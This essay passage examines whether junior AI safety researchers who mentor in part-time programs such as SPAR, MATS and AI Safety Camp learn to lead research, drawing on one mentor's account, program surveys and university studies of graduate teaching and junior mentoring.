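Applying took a few hours, and the four mentees were very capable. Managing them was much harder. The mentor wanted to finish one experiment at a time, to avoid ending the round with three that were each 80% done. But the mentees worked few hours and had little contact with each other, so much of their time went to waste until the mentor gave each one separate work. In the monitor project, the same approach would leave two mentees waiting while the third prepared the long files, when one could have been writing the sabotage and the other setting up the monitor.

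After that, the mentor's job was mainly to give direction and think through experiment design, and the team often had to wait for the mentor. The mentor avoided questions that needed laborious planning or that might show a large piece of work to be useless. As a result, the team continued "for far too long" with work that rested on broken assumptions. They also spent weeks adjusting the same code and rerunning similar experiments without noticing how little progress they were making. These were failures at the lead's job, and regular meetings did not prevent them.

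SPAR's format made it harder to change the project's direction. The mentor felt they had to include everyone's work in the final write-up, so they avoided changes that would have meant discarding a mentee's work. They thought the research would have been slightly better with more freedom, but that SPAR was probably right to accept this tradeoff.

The mentor also learned about choosing a research question. The team wanted to quantify how a language model plans, but the measurements depended so much on the wording of the prompts that they were hard to trust. The mentor concluded that it is much easier to show that a behavior exists, or to establish a lower bound on it. Someone who had only managed the schedule would probably not have learned this.

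For the second project, the mentor had a clearer plan, gave each mentee an independent part from the start and paid more attention to the next milestone. The mentor thought the improvement would have surprised their earlier self, but admitted that fewer unpleasant questions may have come up the second time. Without the mentees' views or an outside assessment, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from practice rather than an easier project.

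During the second project, the mentor got a job as an AI security researcher at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They described it as a place to build skills and did not mention leading a team there. Through SPAR they had learned that they were not yet ready to lead a team to their own standard, but that the remaining gap was "finite" and manageable, and they decided to focus on technical skills first. This is a useful result, though different from becoming a research lead.

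Other mentors' careers are partly documented, but they have left no comparable account of what they learned. Marius Hobbhahn mentored in SPAR's first round as a PhD student and went on to lead Apollo Research. Hobbhahn was already at Apollo when the organizers wrote up that round, so one semester of mentoring can't explain much of that move. Asa Cooper Stickland, then at the University of Edinburgh, mentored in the same round and was a MATS mentor by the following winter. Cooper Stickland had also been a MATS participant, so MATS knew of them independently of SPAR. Another SPAR mentor's web page, *mentorship*, lists a post as a research manager at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative but doesn't show whether one role led to the other.

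Some people become research leads without first mentoring in a part-time program. In *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (2026), Andrew Draganov and Erin Robertson describe how Draganov came to lead a team of eight in London. He was participating in LASR, a full-time research program, when its parent organization asked for help with a funding application, which led to the job. To hire the team, they paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal. Draganov found these proposals and the applicants' references more informative about research ability than the interviews. A former SPAR mentor might do well on such a test because they have already written at least one proposal that a team then had to carry out.

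### What the programs have measured

The testimonials on SPAR's home page come from mentees. One mentee praises a mentor for being "in the trenches with us from the beginning", which suggests that the mentor was attentive but doesn't show whether they got better at mentoring. Another reports starting an AI safety job at Google just as the round ended.

SPAR also says that most projects result in papers, some of them accepted at the machine-learning conferences ICML and NeurIPS. In *SPAR Spring 2026*, it told applicants that the work is a "strong signal" for both mentors and mentees. A paper shows that a team finished something, but not necessarily that the mentor led it well. A strong mentee can rescue a badly led project, and a well-led project can fail because the idea was wrong. One reader of *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR)* (2023), the organizers' report on the first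 round, made a similar point about mentees. The reader warned that people can get lucky or be carried by their collaborators, and that bad results are an especially poor guide to someone's potential.

Continued collaborations are somewhat better evidence, because both sides have chosen to keep working together. So is hiring a former mentee, because the mentor has to live with the decision. SPAR says that many mentors do one or the other, but it gives no figures. Even a high figure would mostly show that mentors had found good people who thought the work was worthwhile. It wouldn't show how much the mentors had learned, because those who were already excellent managers before the round would produce the same figure.

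AI Safety Camp's published results also don't measure how well leads ran their teams. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025) reports papers, community resources, grants for further research and team members who moved into full-time safety work. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated how many new researchers the camp produced and what each one cost. However, the camp's list of projects usually puts the lead's name first, so someone could trace past leads and count how many now direct other people's research.

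According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, mentors estimated that they had become, on average, 18% better at mentoring than if they hadn't mentored that winter. This is the right comparison, but the mentors had to guess how good they would have been otherwise, and it isn't clear what an 18% improvement in mentoring means. The program had only 23 mentors, so a few overestimates could have raised the average considerably.

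In a more informative written answer, one mentor expected to take two or three interns the next summer at CHAI, an AI safety research center at Berkeley, and thought they might otherwise have had the confidence to take only one or two. They estimated that MATS had advanced the number of people they could mentor by three to six months, and considered this more important than the research the project produced. Supervisors are scarce, so a mentor's willingness to take one more intern is valuable. But the answer is evidence that the mentor became more confident, which can happen without an equal gain in skill.

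Seven of that winter's 23 mentors had mentored in an earlier MATS program. This figure doesn't measure what share of earlier mentors chose to return, and it also depends on whom MATS selected. Returning mentors presumably found the program worth their time, but they may have come back for the research help.

MATS mentees, called scholars, rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38% called it the most valuable part of the program. These ratings come closer to measuring mentors' skill because they come from the scholars themselves. To show that mentors improved, MATS would have to compare each mentor's ratings over several rounds. The scholars may also have rated generously, since mentors help decide who continues in the program.

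MATS tries to measure something close to a lead's judgment, but in its scholars, not its mentors. Its scale for research taste runs from 1, for someone who needs a lot of guidance on direction, to 10, for someone who "could be a research team lead". Scholars rated themselves 1.35 points higher at the end than at the beginning. A part-time program could use the same scale for its junior mentors, ideally with ratings from a senior researcher who had seen their decisions during the project.

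### Evidence from universities

Universities have relied on junior mentors for much longer than AI safety has. Feldon and colleagues (2011) ran the best direct test of a related kind of learning, reported in *Graduate Students' Teaching Experiences Improve Their Methodological Research Skills*. They followed 95 science and engineering students in their first three years of graduate school at three American universities; 49 both taught and did research, and 46 only did research. Each student wrote a research proposal in the fall, revised it during the year and submitted it again in the spring. At least two raters with graduate degrees in relevant fields scored the proposals on ten skills.

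The students who taught improved more at two of these skills, writing testable hypotheses and designing experiments. Adjusted for earlier differences, their scores were 0.27 points higher for hypotheses and 0.32 points higher for design. In the main text, Feldon and colleagues describe these as medium-sized effects of 0.40 and 0.48 standard deviations, but their figure captions give 0.58 and 0.63. They found no significant difference for the other skills, such as analyzing data and identifying a study's limitations.

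Their explanation fits SPAR quite well. A graduate research assistant often joins a project after someone else has chosen the question and methods. A teacher who helps students plan their own investigations has to think about hypotheses and designs repeatedly and explain the reasoning aloud. If the students work on different problems, the teacher gets more varied practice. A second-year PhD student who has only worked on a supervisor's question might benefit from mentoring in the same way, perhaps more so if each mentee has a separate part of the project.

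But Feldon and colleagues did not assign students to the two groups at random. They adjusted for previous research experience, two tests of scientific reasoning and scores on the first proposal, but the students who taught may still have differed in other ways, such as motivation. They also tested ten skills, which made them more likely to find a difference by chance. Under a strict correction for ten tests, the result for experimental design would still be significant, but the result for hypotheses would fall just short of significance.

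The students also taught undergraduates or middle-school classes and did not lead research teams. The study lasted an academic year, about three times as long as a SPAR round. It gives some reason to expect a mentor will get better at planning a study, but it didn't test whether people learn to manage a team, abandon a failing experiment or choose an important question.

Research on junior mentors is closer to SPAR's situation, but the evidence is weaker. *Students as ecologists*, a guide to mentoring undergraduate researchers, recommends sharing the mentoring with graduate students and postdocs. It cites a 2009 paper by Dolan and Johnson to support its claim that these junior mentors gain valuable experience. In the arrangement it describes, a faculty member checks in regularly with the undergraduate and discusses good mentoring with the junior mentor. A PhD student who mentors in SPAR may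 have nobody doing what the faculty member does. Their own supervisor could help, but has no role in the program.

*Mentoring future mentors in undergraduate medical education* reports interviews with twelve medical students and junior doctors who had mentored more junior colleagues on research projects. Eight had become mentors partly to develop leadership skills, but their motive doesn't show whether they developed them. All twelve had been mentoring for at least a year, including the five who were still on their first project or had just finished it. A SPAR mentor has only three months, and so will see much less of how a mentee develops.

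Universities often don't train their mentors either. *Utilizing mentorship education to promote a culturally responsive research training environment* reports on 108 faculty members who attended workshops. Of these, 63% had already mentored at least six graduate students, but only 44% had ever had mentor training, though faculty who sign up for a workshop may not be typical. So SPAR's light support for mentors seems fairly normal, but it may still be inadequate.

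One advantage of mentoring in a program rather than a university lab is that employers can check the work more easily. Higino, Barros and colleagues (2023), in *Postdoctoral scientists are mentors, and it is time to recognize their work*, argue that postdocs are effective mentors but seldom get formal credit for it. A SPAR mentor's name is on a public project, so an employer can at least find the mentees and ask them what the mentor was like.

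### Objections to junior mentors

A mentor with poor research taste may pass it on. Mentees who are new to the field will find this hard to notice, and may spend three months learning to answer a question that an experienced researcher would have rejected. SPAR reduces this risk by requiring junior mentors to stay close to their existing research, but PhD students can also have bad ideas about their own subject.

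One of the most junior mentors in MATS had about four years of experience in machine learning, including just over two in AI safety, and had already mentored several people. In a discussion about how to choose a mentor, they acknowledged that inexperience has disadvantages but said they could offer a more collaborative relationship that felt less like working for a boss. They were also happy to do things that senior mentors might be too busy for, such as reviewing code.

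Other observations support parts of this. Raymond D (2023), who had taken part in MATS, wrote in *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes* that the most junior mentors more often wanted collaborators, while senior ones tended to want people who could either run experiments for them or find their own projects. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, based on an independent researcher's interviews with participants and mentors from an earlier version of the camp in which teams chose their own projects, reports that participants got surprisingly little from mentorship unless the mentor "really put in the hours". Some scholars in the MATS survey also complained about mentors who were barely involved, even though MATS has a higher bar for mentors than SPAR.

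More time with a mentor doesn't make up for a bad research question, but it does help the mentor catch mistakes. A junior mentor who gives only two hours a week loses that advantage.

Many mentors may also practice without finding out how well they are doing. Mentees who want a reference or a job have a reason not to complain, and MATS found that scholars sometimes hid problems from their mentors for this reason. Raymond D, whose mentor was on another continent, noticed that working remotely makes it easier to hide a lack of progress. A SPAR mentor could run unhelpful meetings for three months and think they were going well because no one complained.

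The MATS research managers helped mentors get feedback. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after a research manager passed on the scholars' feedback. Another heard about small problems in time to address them at the next meeting, and thought they would otherwise have noticed them much later or not at all. Kairos' planned research managers could do the same for SPAR. AI Safety Camp would find this harder, at least with the staff it had for its ninth edition, which two organizers ran for 159 participants, according to *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*.

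The short length of a round is another limitation. MATS' interviewees doubted that three months could show whether a mentee works independently, and the same doubt applies to mentors. The SPAR mentor who ran two projects learned during the first that they avoided difficult decisions, and could work on this only in the second. Someone who stops after one round may learn what their weaknesses are but not improve on them.

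Mentoring also takes time away from the mentor's own research. In the MATS survey, 74% of mentors said it competed with their existing projects, and 95% said taking on another scholar would have slowed their own projects. Mentors hope the mentees' work will make up for some of this lost time, but far fewer MATS mentors than expected found that the program had advanced their agenda. MATS attributes this mainly to first-time mentors who had hoped for more than was possible in ten weeks. SPAR mentees work part-time, so a first-time SPAR mentor should expect even less.

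Some of the mentor's mistakes harm the mentees. If four mentees who each work ten hours a week lose three weeks to bad planning, they waste 120 hours, nearly twice what a mentor working five hours a week spends on the whole round. They may also end up with a weaker paper or a worse impression of research, and they had no say in the planning.

However, most of these mentees might otherwise have had no mentor. When MATS asked its scholars what they would have done that winter without the program, only 13% expected to be doing independent alignment research with a mentor, while 24% expected to do it without one. One MATS mentor thought that two fewer people would have had the chance to try research if the mentor hadn't taken part. The mentor also thought that people become good researchers partly by spending time on research, even when some of the projects fail.

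That is a good argument for letting junior researchers mentor, but it doesn't justify leaving them to make avoidable mistakes. A first-time mentor can start with one or two mentees and ask a more experienced researcher to review the plan before the round begins. The mentor can also tell applicants that they haven't led a project before, so that anyone who would prefer an experienced mentor can choose another project.
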